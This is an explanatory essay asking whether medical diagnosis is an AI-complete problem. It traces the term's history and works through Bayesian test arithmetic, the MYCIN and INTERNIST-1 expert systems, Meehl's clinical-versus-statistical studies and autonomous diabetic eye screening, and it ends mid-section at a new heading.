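# Is medical diagnosis an AI-complete problem, and what would that mean for when healthcare is automated?

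## What "AI-complete" means and what the claim about diagnosis says

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a problem AI-complete when they think solving it would require a machine with general, human-level intelligence. Medical diagnosis, the work of finding out which condition explains a patient's complaint, looks like a good candidate. Doctors spend years learning to do it, they use a lot of ordinary knowledge about people, and programmers have been trying to automate it for more than half a century. It is hard to settle whether the label fits, partly because the term looks mathematical but people mostly use it loosely.

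### The analogy with NP-completeness

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", according to Roman Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012). An early use appears in Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), an MIT study of what AI could do for diplomats. Mallery thanked Montalvo, among others, at the end of the study. In a footnote, he argued that natural language processing was AI-complete because fully solving it would require fully solving AI.

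The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from mathematics. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, even if nobody knows a quick way to find one. For example, a school with a list of students and their exams may want to fit all the exams into ten slots so that nobody has two at once. Checking a finished timetable is easy, but as far as anyone knows, finding one may take an amount of time that increases extremely fast as the school grows.

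A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. A reduction is a fast procedure that translates any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that the answer to the second gives the answer to the first. Exam timetabling is complete for the class NP, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for packing lorries, planning delivery routes and many other problems. In 1972 Richard Karp proved mathematically that 21 problems are NP-complete, and others have added to the list since.

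Programmers kept the general idea but not the proofs. In the 1993 version of the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, an *AI-complete* problem is one whose solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the synthesis of human-level intelligence. Such a problem is, in other words, "just too hard". The entry's two examples are building a system that sees as well as a person and building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a person. The editors wrote that either might look like a self-contained module, but that every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context it seemed to need. The 2003 version has an updated year and the same examples.

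Other lists of AI-complete problems were longer. Yampolskiy quotes a 1992 encyclopedia of AI that included problem solving and knowledge representation alongside vision and language, and names machine translation as a strong candidate. Large language models now translate routinely, and many also describe photographs. Either the old lists were wrong or these models are more general than earlier systems, and it is hard to tell which because people tend to redefine intelligence after each success. The lists were based on the failure of every attempt up to then, and those failures are as much evidence of weaknesses in the attempts as of the difficulty of the problems.

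### Attempts to make the analogy exact

Theorists often study what a computer could do if it had an "oracle" that answered a certain kind of question in a single step. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) uses a human as the oracle. In the simplest version, as Yampolskiy summarises it, the human answers instantly. In others, the human takes longer over longer questions, is right only with some probability, or does better for pay. A theorist can then classify a problem by how much of the effort falls to the human and how much to the machine. Applied to diagnosis, this would usefully describe how the work is divided, but it would not prove that some minimum share must always fall to a human or to something just as intelligent.

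Yampolskiy extended the analogy by defining an oracle, a function that takes in a string of text or data and returns whatever the union of all human minds could return. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and if any other problem the oracle can solve can be converted into it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

He then proved that the Turing Test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, meets both conditions. The oracle can pass because it is by definition as good as people are. Any problem the oracle can solve is a string whose answer is another string, so the judge can pose it as a question. The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definitions, since the test allows any question. Yampolskiy could then look for other AI-complete problems by converting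 the Turing Test into them. Question answering qualifies, provided that a question may refer back to earlier ones. Chess does not, because the starting position holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question.

Diagnosis probably meets the first condition, since doctors do diagnose people, although a string of data is a poor substitute for seeing a patient. The second condition requires a method for turning any question a person can answer, such as one about a contract or a sonnet, into a patient whose correct diagnosis reveals the answer, and nobody has one. Diagnosis could still count as AI-complete if it includes talking to patients as well as a doctor does, because a patient may bring up the contract or the sonnet. But the same argument would apply to hairdressing, since the completeness comes from the conversation rather than from medicine.

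Even a successful reduction would leave open how hard most diagnosis is, because completeness concerns a problem's hardest instances and clinics mostly see ordinary ones. The oracle also stands for the abilities of actual people, which nobody has defined mathematically. Guerzhoy (2026) ran into the same obstacles in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, which translates well-known arguments about the limits of language models into the theory of computation. Even the arguments that could be stated exactly were far from provable, usually because cognitive science is too undeveloped or because a worst-case result leaves the average case open. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof that machine learning cannot feasibly reach human-like intelligence, but Guerzhoy reads it as showing only that some functions are unlearnable, not that human language is one of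 them.

In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, whose work Yampolskiy also reviews, proposed a definition that doesn't use reductions. Under it, an AI problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find. Diagnosis across its full range may well have met that standard for decades. But the standard relies on expert opinion, and a problem stops meeting it as soon as somebody writes a program that solves it.

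In *AI-completeness*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, John McCarthy (2007) described the notion as worthwhile even though nobody had proved any problem to be AI-complete. His own candidate was deciding whether a sentence of formal logic is valid, which no algorithm can do in every case. Yampolskiy later published a result on the Turing Test, but still nobody has proved that a practical task involving patients is AI-complete.

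### What a doctor does

Suppose a man of 52 comes to a clinic short of breath. The doctor begins with the history, which is the patient's own account and his answers to questions. The patient thinks he has had a chest infection for three days. When the doctor asks about recent months, he mentions a knee operation three weeks ago, which he had not thought worth bringing up. The doctor asked because clots can form in the legs after surgery and travel to the lungs. The doctor was already choosing questions with a possible diagnosis in mind. The doctor then examines him and finds a fast pulse, clear-sounding lungs, and one warm, swollen calf.

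The doctor uses these findings to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain them. A clot in the lung is now near the top, with pneumonia and heart failure below it. The ranking reflects danger as well as probability, so a doctor will often rule out an unlikely but deadly condition before a more likely but minor one. The doctor then uses the list to choose tests. A blood test for clotting is often a cheap first step, but a recent operation can raise the result even without a clot, so the doctor goes straight to a scan.

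The scan shows no clot and a patch of infection. The doctor moves pneumonia to the top of the list and perhaps goes back to ask about fever. The swollen calf is still unexplained and may need its own scan. At some point the doctor treats one explanation as good enough to act on, while staying ready to drop it.

Management, which includes treatment, further tests, referral and follow-up, comes after diagnosis or alongside it. If the scan had shown a clot, the doctor would have had to decide whether drugs that hinder clotting were safe for a man with a recent surgical wound. That takes a different skill from identifying the clot. A doctor's job also includes other work, such as carrying out procedures and persuading frightened patients to have them. Permission to practise is separate from these skills. Mallery wrote in 1988 that medical expert systems were "never left alone with the patient",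 because doctors checked each diagnosis before acting on it. Even an excellent program could have worked under that supervision.

### The arithmetic of a test result

Some of the reasoning in a diagnosis is arithmetic. Suppose 2% of patients with a certain complaint have a certain disease. A test for the disease has a sensitivity of 90% (it is positive in 90% of people who have the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it is negative in 90% of people who don't). A patient with the complaint who tests positive has about a 16% chance of having the disease.

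Take 1,000 such patients. Twenty have the disease, and 18 of those test positive. Of the 980 who do not have it, 98 test positive as well. That makes 116 positive results, and 18 of the 116 belong to people who are ill, which is about 15.5%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

P(disease | positive) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.155

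People tend to guess a much higher figure, though a pocket calculator is enough to work out the right one. A second positive result from a different, equally accurate test would raise the figure to about 62%, provided the two tests' errors are independent.

But somebody had to supply the inputs to the calculation. The 2% holds for a particular kind of patient at a particular kind of clinic, and somebody has to decide which kind this patient is. Whether two tests err independently is a medical judgement. Most importantly, the formula can only weigh diseases that are already on the list, so if the doctor had never thought of a clot, the calculation would not have added one. People who think diagnosis needs general intelligence tend to argue that finding the hypotheses and the numbers requires it, because this takes common sense about how people live.

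### Two claims under one label

"Diagnosis is AI-complete" combines two claims that need different evidence. The necessity claim is that matching doctors across the full range of diagnosis requires general human-level intelligence. The Jargon File uses the term in this sense, where a solution presupposes strong AI. The sufficiency claim is that a machine able to diagnose across that full range could also do, or be adapted to do, other intellectual work at human level. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* discusses AI-completeness in this second sense, as a problem whose solution would let people build an intelligent machine as a byproduct. *AI-Complete*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, combines the two claims by defining the solution as "equivalent" to creating general intelligence. It adds that people usually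 use the term just to convey how hard a problem is.

Timothy Chow (2007) gave the most workable version of sufficiency in *AI-completeness*, a posting to the same mailing list as McCarthy's. He calls a problem AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it can also produce a solver for any other problem that needs intelligence. The first solver itself need not be any use on the other problems. Noughts and crosses is not AI-complete by this definition, because people know how to program it and the method doesn't help them program original mathematics.

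If the necessity claim is strictly true, so is the sufficiency claim, because any machine that matched doctors would already have general intelligence. But the sufficiency claim could be true without the necessity claim. A company might build a system that is expert across the whole of diagnosis but hopeless at everything else, and then use the same training methods to build another that drafts contracts. The first system would be enough to refute the necessity claim, but the sufficiency claim might well be true in Chow's version. Refuting the sufficiency claim would also require showing that the methods used to build the diagnostic system could not produce other abilities.

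The necessity claim covers the full range of diagnosis, so it would be true if even one kind of case were beyond any narrow machine. It doesn't follow that most visits need general intelligence, which is a much stronger claim. A problem can be hard in general and still have easy cases. Exam timetabling, for example, is NP-complete, but small schools can work out their timetables on a whiteboard.

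A machine might therefore handle the sore throats and rashes and refer the rest to a doctor. To do that, it must first recognise which cases are hard, and lung cancer can begin as an ordinary cough. If recognising a hard case takes the same judgement as solving it, every consultation could need a doctor, even if few cases are hard. But not every consultation would need one if a crude rule, such as referring any cough that lasts more than three weeks, caught nearly all the hard cases.

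If most visits require general intelligence, diagnosis can't be automated until machines reach human-level intelligence, so a forecast of when they will also gives the earliest date for automated diagnosis. If only a few visits require it, machines could be diagnosing most patients years earlier. When they work without doctors would then depend on when they can do the rest of a doctor's job and when they are permitted to do it alone.

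## MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, and the argument that diagnosis needs common sense

In the 1970s, two programs began giving medical advice at close to a specialist's level, without anything like general intelligence. Researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections. A team at the University of Pittsburgh wrote INTERNIST-1, which tried to diagnose almost anything in internal medicine, the branch that treats adults without surgery. Both programs seem to count against the necessity claim, but many researchers concluded from their failures that diagnosis takes common sense, and doctors still make versions of that argument.

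### MYCIN

MYCIN's developers wrote down what specialists in infectious disease told them as several hundred if-then rules. One of the rules, in plain words, was:

> If the organism is Gram-positive (it holds a purple dye), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. If the doctor was sure about the dye and the shape but only 0.8 sure about the chains, MYCIN multiplied the two numbers and gave streptococcus 0.56. If all the conditions were certain and a second rule also pointed to streptococcus, with a factor of 0.4, the second rule removed 40% of the remaining doubt:

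0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

These numbers look like probabilities but don't obey the laws of probability. Szolovits and Pauker later recalled in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that the developers had to revise the scheme when it worked badly in practice.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal, which was to recommend a treatment if some organism called for one. It searched for rules that could establish whether there was such an organism, then for rules that could establish whether the conditions of those rules were met, and so on. When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor, who typed in a single word or a standard phrase.

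The choice of task also made MYCIN's job easier than full diagnosis. Leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far more dangerous than giving the drugs. So when the evidence strongly supported two infections, MYCIN recommended treatment for both, without having to determine which one the patient had.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. The team wrote a summary of each case, and MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each used it to prescribe a treatment. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a more junior specialist, a doctor in training and a medical student. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received,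 which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one set came from a computer.

The raters found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. The best faculty specialist was close behind MYCIN, with 50 acceptable ratings out of 80 to its 52. In all ten cases, MYCIN's drugs would have worked against the organism that turned out to be responsible. The same was true for three of the faculty specialists and for the patients' own doctors, but the patients' doctors often prescribed two or three antibiotics when one or none was needed.

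Ten cases is a small sample, and the raters often disagreed with each other. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four rated penicillin alone as unacceptable because they would have added a second drug. Still, the test was blind and the human competition was strong, so it is good evidence that MYCIN could choose antibiotics from a vignette about as well as a specialist. But choosing antibiotics is as much management as diagnosis, and doctors had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to write down.

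### INTERNIST-1

INTERNIST-1 had a much wider scope. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a prominent clinician, led the work, which took about 15 person-years. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the resulting profiles of more than 500 diseases. The profiles used a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, which could be symptoms, facts from the patient's history, physical signs or test results.

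The team rated each finding in three ways. Its *evoking strength* for a disease was how strongly the finding should make a doctor suspect that disease. Its *frequency* was how often people with the disease have the finding. Its *import* was how badly the finding needs an explanation in any patient at all. The ratings were the team's own judgements, since the medical literature mostly lacked the figures. INTERNIST-1 then converted them into points for or against each disease:

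| Rating | Finding is present and the disease explains it (evoking strength) | Finding is absent though the disease often causes it (frequency) | Finding is present but the disease doesn't explain it (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has jaundice, has been drinking recently, and is tender in the upper right of the abdomen, but has no fever. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, the three findings present have evoking strengths of 1, 2 and 2, so they add 4, 10 and 10 points. Most people with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, so the lack of one subtracts 15. If the patient also has a finding of import 3 that the disease can't explain, that subtracts another 10, and the total is −1.

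A disease with a total of −1 could still win, because only the lead over rival diseases mattered. INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise the patient might have both. It settled on the top disease once that disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest rival, a little more than the 80 points that a single decisive finding was worth. Until then, it asked about findings that would rule some diseases out if five or more were close together, or findings that would confirm the top disease if it was clearly ahead. After settling on a disease, the program set aside all the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest, but it could not go back and revise that diagnosis.

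Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 case records that the Massachusetts General Hospital had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1969. The journal prints these hard cases as exercises, in which an invited doctor, the discussant, reasons through the evidence before a pathologist gives the answer. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses, and the testers marked each diagnosis mainly against the pathologists' findings.

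| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's own doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses added | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, the hospital's doctors found 28, and the discussants found 35. That is impressive for a program that essentially adds up points. But the team had dropped 23 of the 42 cases it reviewed because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program's profiles. That was reasonable for a test of the method, but a hospital can't drop patients this way. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

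The errors were often errors of understanding. The most common, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low blood potassium and a brain disturbance that liver disease can cause. Low potassium can help trigger that disturbance, so a doctor would have asked what had lowered the potassium. INTERNIST-1 listed both in one profile without marking which was the cause and which the effect, so it treated the brain disturbance as the explanation for the low potassium and didn't search for another. It also couldn't represent the order in which symptoms appeared or where organs are in the body. Another patient had an inflamed pancreas and something pressing on the stomach. The program couldn't distinguish pressure from the pancreas from pressure from the liver, and it diagnosed a liver tumour.

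A decade later the results had not changed much. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a direct descendant of INTERNIST-1, on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses a program listed were relevant, and the lists included fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. However, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and, on reflection, found relevant. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for doctors who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the others, so the user already had to be fairly good at diagnosis.

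### The argument in four premises

Several researchers of the time tried to say what the programs lacked. Together, their points make an argument for the necessity claim:

1. Diagnosis begins with an open question. Before anybody can choose among diseases, somebody has to work out what kind of problem the patient has and which diseases to consider.
2. Choosing among the diseases takes an understanding of causes, including how illnesses develop, affect one another and respond to treatment.
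3. Diagnosing and treating people safely also takes common sense about the everyday world, and a sense of where one's own knowledge runs out.
4. Only a machine with general, human-level intelligence could do all of this as well as a doctor.

If all four are true, so is the necessity claim.

In his influential paper *Clinical Judgment and Computers*, the physician Marsden Blois (1980) distinguished judgement from computation. He argued that people can make any medical inference by judgement, but only some of these inferences can also be computed. At the start of a consultation, almost anything could be wrong with the patient, and almost any fact about the patient's life could matter. By the end, the doctor may face a narrow question, such as what a set of blood results implies. Blois thought people were better suited to the start of a consultation and computers to the narrow questions at the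 end.

Pople came to a similar view from building INTERNIST-1. In *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, Pople (1982) observed that most diagnostic programs work from a fixed list of possible diseases, so the doctor has to know which list is right before using the program. Such programs often did as well as experienced clinicians, but doctors rarely need help once they have the right list. Studies of doctors showed that they form a few hypotheses very early, from very little information, and so turn the open question "what is wrong?" into closed ones such as "is it X or Y?" Pople compared this to the way an architect starts with a blank sheet of paper and gradually adds constraints until the problem is manageable. But unlike an architect, who can add an arbitrary constraint and still end up with a house, a doctor who does so may miss the disease.

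INTERNIST-1 is a partial answer to premise 1. It built its own list of possible diseases from the findings, and switched from one line of questioning to another when the scores changed. Pople complained that it did this clumsily. In one case the patient had a fever, trouble in several organs, and recent contact with small wild animals. He expected most experienced doctors to put these together at once and consider leptospirosis, an infection that animals carry. INTERNIST-1 began with several unsuitable lists. But Pople took this as a reason to write a better program, and he was already planning one, called CADUCEUS. Neither program could decide what counted as a finding. A person had to listen to the patient's story and translate it into the 3,550 permitted terms.

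The case for premise 2 rests on the ways illnesses vary. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, argued that rules recorded what experts do but not why. As a system grew, new rules interfered with old ones in ways its builders had trouble predicting. Programs like INTERNIST-1, which matched patients against disease profiles, performed badly when a disease took an unusual form, changed over time or overlapped with another disease. They thought that only programs that reasoned about causes could handle so many variations. For example, such a program could detect that a patient had not lost enough blood to explain a severe anaemia, and look for another source of bleeding or a laboratory error.

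Szolovits and Pauker describe a patient with two diseases, one of which raises the level of a salt in the blood while the other lowers it. The two effects may cancel out and leave a normal reading. A program that links diseases to typical findings would have to link both diseases to a normal result, which makes no sense unless the program can represent what each disease does. This situation is common, because doctors create it on purpose whenever they give a drug to offset the effects of a disease, and many patients who come to a clinic are already taking medication.

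Researchers did write programs that reasoned about causes, but only in small areas of medicine. ABEL, which diagnosed disorders of the blood's acids and salts, had five levels of detail. It started with simple associations and went deeper when something didn't fit. In practice, almost any surprise sent it to the most detailed level, which would have taken far too much time and computation across the whole of medicine. Szolovits and Pauker asked how a program could recognise that an apparently simple case was complicated without concluding that every case was. A machine that handles easy patients and refers the rest would need this ability.

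John McCarthy, who later took up the idea of AI-completeness, gave the best-known example for premise 3 in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He imagined telling MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before that. Any doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too.

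McCarthy explained the mistake by listing what MYCIN could represent. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It didn't predict the effects of treatments, so nobody could ask it what might go wrong if the patient took penicillin. It also couldn't represent two things happening at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient becomes dehydrated, and McCarthy considered that a major unsolved problem for AI in general. He added that a more advanced MYCIN might have to know that patients won't take a bad-tasting medicine unless somebody convinces them they need it.

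A programmer could easily fix the cholera mistake by adding a rule about fluids. The example is strong evidence for premise 3 only if there are many such gaps and nobody can list them in advance. McCarthy believed this about common sense in general, but he was cautious about medicine. When an audience member pressed him, he replied that the need for common sense "is not a truism", and that plenty of useful programs did without it. The physician using MYCIN was supposed to supply the common sense, and McCarthy said it was not clear whether the program needed any of its own. The question is harder for an autonomous system, because its advice takes effect without a clinician first reviewing the case and noticing that the patient needs fluids.

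Shortliffe, who had led the development of MYCIN, shared the worry. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, he and Clancey admitted that medical AI was "simplistic" in leaving out areas of knowledge and common sense that can be crucial to good decisions. When Shortliffe and a colleague surveyed doctors about what they wanted from a computer consultant, common sense was among the six features the doctors rated most important.

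Premise 4 goes well beyond what most of these writers argued. Pople wanted to program the open-ended start of diagnosis, and Schwartz and his co-authors thought it possible that by 2000 a range of programs would greatly assist doctors. They were describing what programs still lacked, and a machine might have everything that matters in medicine without being generally intelligent.

### Recent versions of the argument

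Clinicians still defend the first three premises, often in stronger terms than the researchers of the 1980s used. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 doctors at Ghent University Hospital about software that supports medical decisions. Some believed that nobody could automate clinical reasoning, because every consultation is unique and no set of rules can capture it, though the interviewers noted that several gave no clear reason for this view. Almost all 24 also considered, at some point, that their job might become fully automated, and one thought that a system with all the necessary information would often be more reliable than a person. The interviews are good evidence of what doctors believe, but not of whether they are right. The objection about rules also applies less to modern systems, which learn from examples.

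Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, make an argument meant to apply to every kind of system, based partly on a count of the classifiers that diagnosis would require. Most of the AI devices that regulators have cleared do one task each, such as spotting one disease on one kind of scan. They estimate that covering all of diagnosis this way would take between 4,500 and 18,750 separate classifiers. The figure rises to between 50,000 and 150,000 after allowing for disease subtypes, stages, patient ages and makes of equipment. The devices cleared so far cover less than 1% of this.

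The count is a fair argument against automating diagnosis one scan at a time, but it has little bearing on a single system that covers many diseases. INTERNIST-1 covered more than 500 diseases in one program in 1982, and users can ask a language model about any disease in its training text. If anything, the count suggests that a machine doctor would have to be general across medicine, which is still much less than being general across all intellectual work.

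Toma and Yusupov also argue that an AI system learns from a population, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. A model might put the probability of pneumonia at 0.87 for someone with a particular X-ray, but it can't establish whether this person is among the 87 in 100 who have it or the 13 who don't. They believe that better algorithms and more data could never close this gap, and that only clinical judgement can.

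This argument also applies to doctors, who learn from other patients in textbooks, in trials and on the ward, and who have to act on probabilities too. If learning from a population rules out a sound decision about an individual, it does so for doctors and for a machine with full human-level intelligence as well. The argument therefore can't show that diagnosis needs human-level intelligence.

Doctors do often have more information about the patient. Toma and Yusupov describe a doctor noticing how someone walks in, a fruity smell on the breath, a tremor in the voice, or a worried look between relatives. A program that reads only the written notes misses all of this unless somebody writes it down. This supports premise 1, since these are the kinds of clue that start a diagnosis, but it concerns what information reaches the machine. A camera and a microphone would supply some of that information,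 but not the smell.

### Formulas against clinicians

The most serious reply to the argument is older than MYCIN. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of reaching a conclusion about a person from a set of facts. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, somebody puts the facts into a fixed procedure, such as an equation, and accepts the result. Meehl found that the equations, which were often very simple, generally did at least as well as the experts.

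Researchers kept repeating the comparison, and the result held up. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies on a wide range of subjects and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always equal or superior. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of the studies published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on how the analysts did the comparison. Clinicians' informal judgement was more accurate in no more than about 5% of the 136, according to the summary in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In most of the remaining studies, the two methods were about equally accurate.

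These results count most directly against premise 2. A typical formula contains no account of causes. It adds up weighted facts, much as INTERNIST-1 did, but it usually matches or beats an expert who understands the mechanism. The results also make it hard to believe Toma and Yusupov's claim that clinical judgement has a special power to get from statistics to the individual patient. If it did, clinicians should regularly beat formulas at predicting what will happen to individuals, but they don't.

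But the studies aren't evidence against premise 1, because in each comparison somebody had already decided what to predict and which facts to collect. The clinician and the formula then competed at the narrow end of the process, where Blois thought computers belonged. A doctor seeing a breathless patient for the first time doesn't yet know which of many formulas to use. Many of the studies also weren't about diagnosis, since the meta-analysis covered predictions about human behaviour as well as health.

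Meehl himself described the kind of case in which a clinician should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs were too rare to be included in the equation, but anyone who knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get around can see that the prediction no longer holds.

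The broken leg supports premise 3, and McCarthy's cholera patient is a similar example. Tetracycline is a reasonable treatment for the bacteria, but the patient's rapid loss of fluid overrides it. The recent knee operation of the breathless man described earlier is another such fact, if a formula for chest infections leaves surgery out. Each of these facts is easy to add once somebody has thought of it, but no designer can think of all of them.

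How much this matters depends on how often such facts turn up and how well people recognise them. The 136 studies suggest that these facts are uncommon or that clinicians see them where they don't exist, because otherwise the clinicians would have won more often. A broken leg is an unusually clear exception because anyone can check it and its effect is nearly certain. A doctor's feeling that a patient is different is much less reliable. Still, a few real exceptions would be enough to keep the necessity claim plausible, though not the stronger claim about most visits.

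### Whether a machine has to think like a doctor

The claim that diagnosis needs common sense is about what it takes to match doctors' results, and a machine might match them without thinking as doctors do. McCarthy himself cited chess as a task that a program managed without common sense. Schwartz and colleagues recount that most researchers, disappointed by the first mathematical methods in the 1960s, came to believe that a program would have to imitate experts in some way to perform like one. If they were right, evidence about how doctors think would also be evidence about what a machine needs. But even Pople, who preferred to copy experts, granted that this was not necessarily the only way to build an expert system.

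MYCIN's test shows that working differently from a human expert can be an advantage. The human prescribers chose treatments that failed to cover the actual organism seven times, five of them for one patient with tuberculous meningitis. One subtle clue was that the patient's headache and other symptoms had lasted a week before admission. A human expert has to think of tuberculosis, but MYCIN checked for such risk factors every time. Yu and colleagues pointed out that a program never omits a rare disease once it is in the rules.

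So doctors' use of causal reasoning and common sense doesn't prove that a machine needs them, but it does give a reason to expect that a machine without them will fail on different cases from a doctor, perhaps including some that no doctor would find hard. Cholera is easy to diagnose and has a well-known treatment, yet Yu and colleagues could have tested MYCIN on a hundred more meningitis cases without discovering that its advice would let a cholera patient die of dehydration.

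One reply to premise 4 is that machines may be able to acquire common sense without general intelligence and without programmers writing it down. McCarthy and his colleagues expected to express it in logic, fact by fact, and found this extremely difficult. Language models have since learned much everyday knowledge from ordinary text, including what cholera does to people and why someone with a broken leg stays at home, and they do well on published hospital cases. Whether that makes them generally intelligent is disputed. If they are not, but can still match doctors at the open-ended start of a consultation as well as at its narrower end, then premise 4 is false and the necessity claim loses its main support.

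## Eye screening and radiology as tests of automating one task and a whole job

MYCIN's developers expected a physician to check its advice. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous system in medicine, which needs no such check. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that machines would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images. Since then, few American clinics have used autonomous eye screening, although it works well, and radiologists have stayed scarce and well paid.

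### One question about the retina

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, works best early, when there are often no symptoms, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. Fewer than half of American patients follow this advice, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

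IDx-DR works from four photographs. Clinic staff take two of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. One algorithm checks that the photographs are clear and show the right area. Another looks for the typical signs of retinopathy, with separate detectors for tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It then combines the detectors' outputs to determine whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina. If so, the patient should see an eye specialist. If not, the patient should return for another test in a year, as Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) explains.

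If the photographs are too poor, the staff member tries again, up to three times. If that fails, the patient gets eye drops that widen the pupils, and the staff member has three more attempts. If those also fail, the system reports insufficient quality and gives no diagnosis.

Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR in 2017 at ten primary care practices. Its maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm kept the software locked until the results were final. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Of the 900 people who enrolled, 819 had both a diagnosis from the system and a reference standard to compare it with. The reference standard came from a reading centre in Wisconsin, where three experienced readers graded each patient's photographs and the majority decided. The readers had better photographs than IDx-DR did. Expert photographers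 took them in stereo, through widened pupils, and captured more than twice as much of the retina.

| | Readers found more than mild retinopathy | Readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |

After small statistical adjustments, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. About 27% of the people with a positive result didn't have the disease and would have seen a specialist unnecessarily. About 4% of those with a negative result did have it, but IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 patients whose retinopathy threatened their sight. In three earlier studies, eye doctors who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough, but IDx-DR is probably at least as good at this task as many specialists.

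IDx-DR gave no diagnosis to 33 people, about 4% of those with a reference standard. Ten of the 33 had the disease, so treating an unreadable photograph as a negative result would be dangerous. At Johns Hopkins, primary care clinics refer such patients to a specialist (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*).

### What the eye system settles

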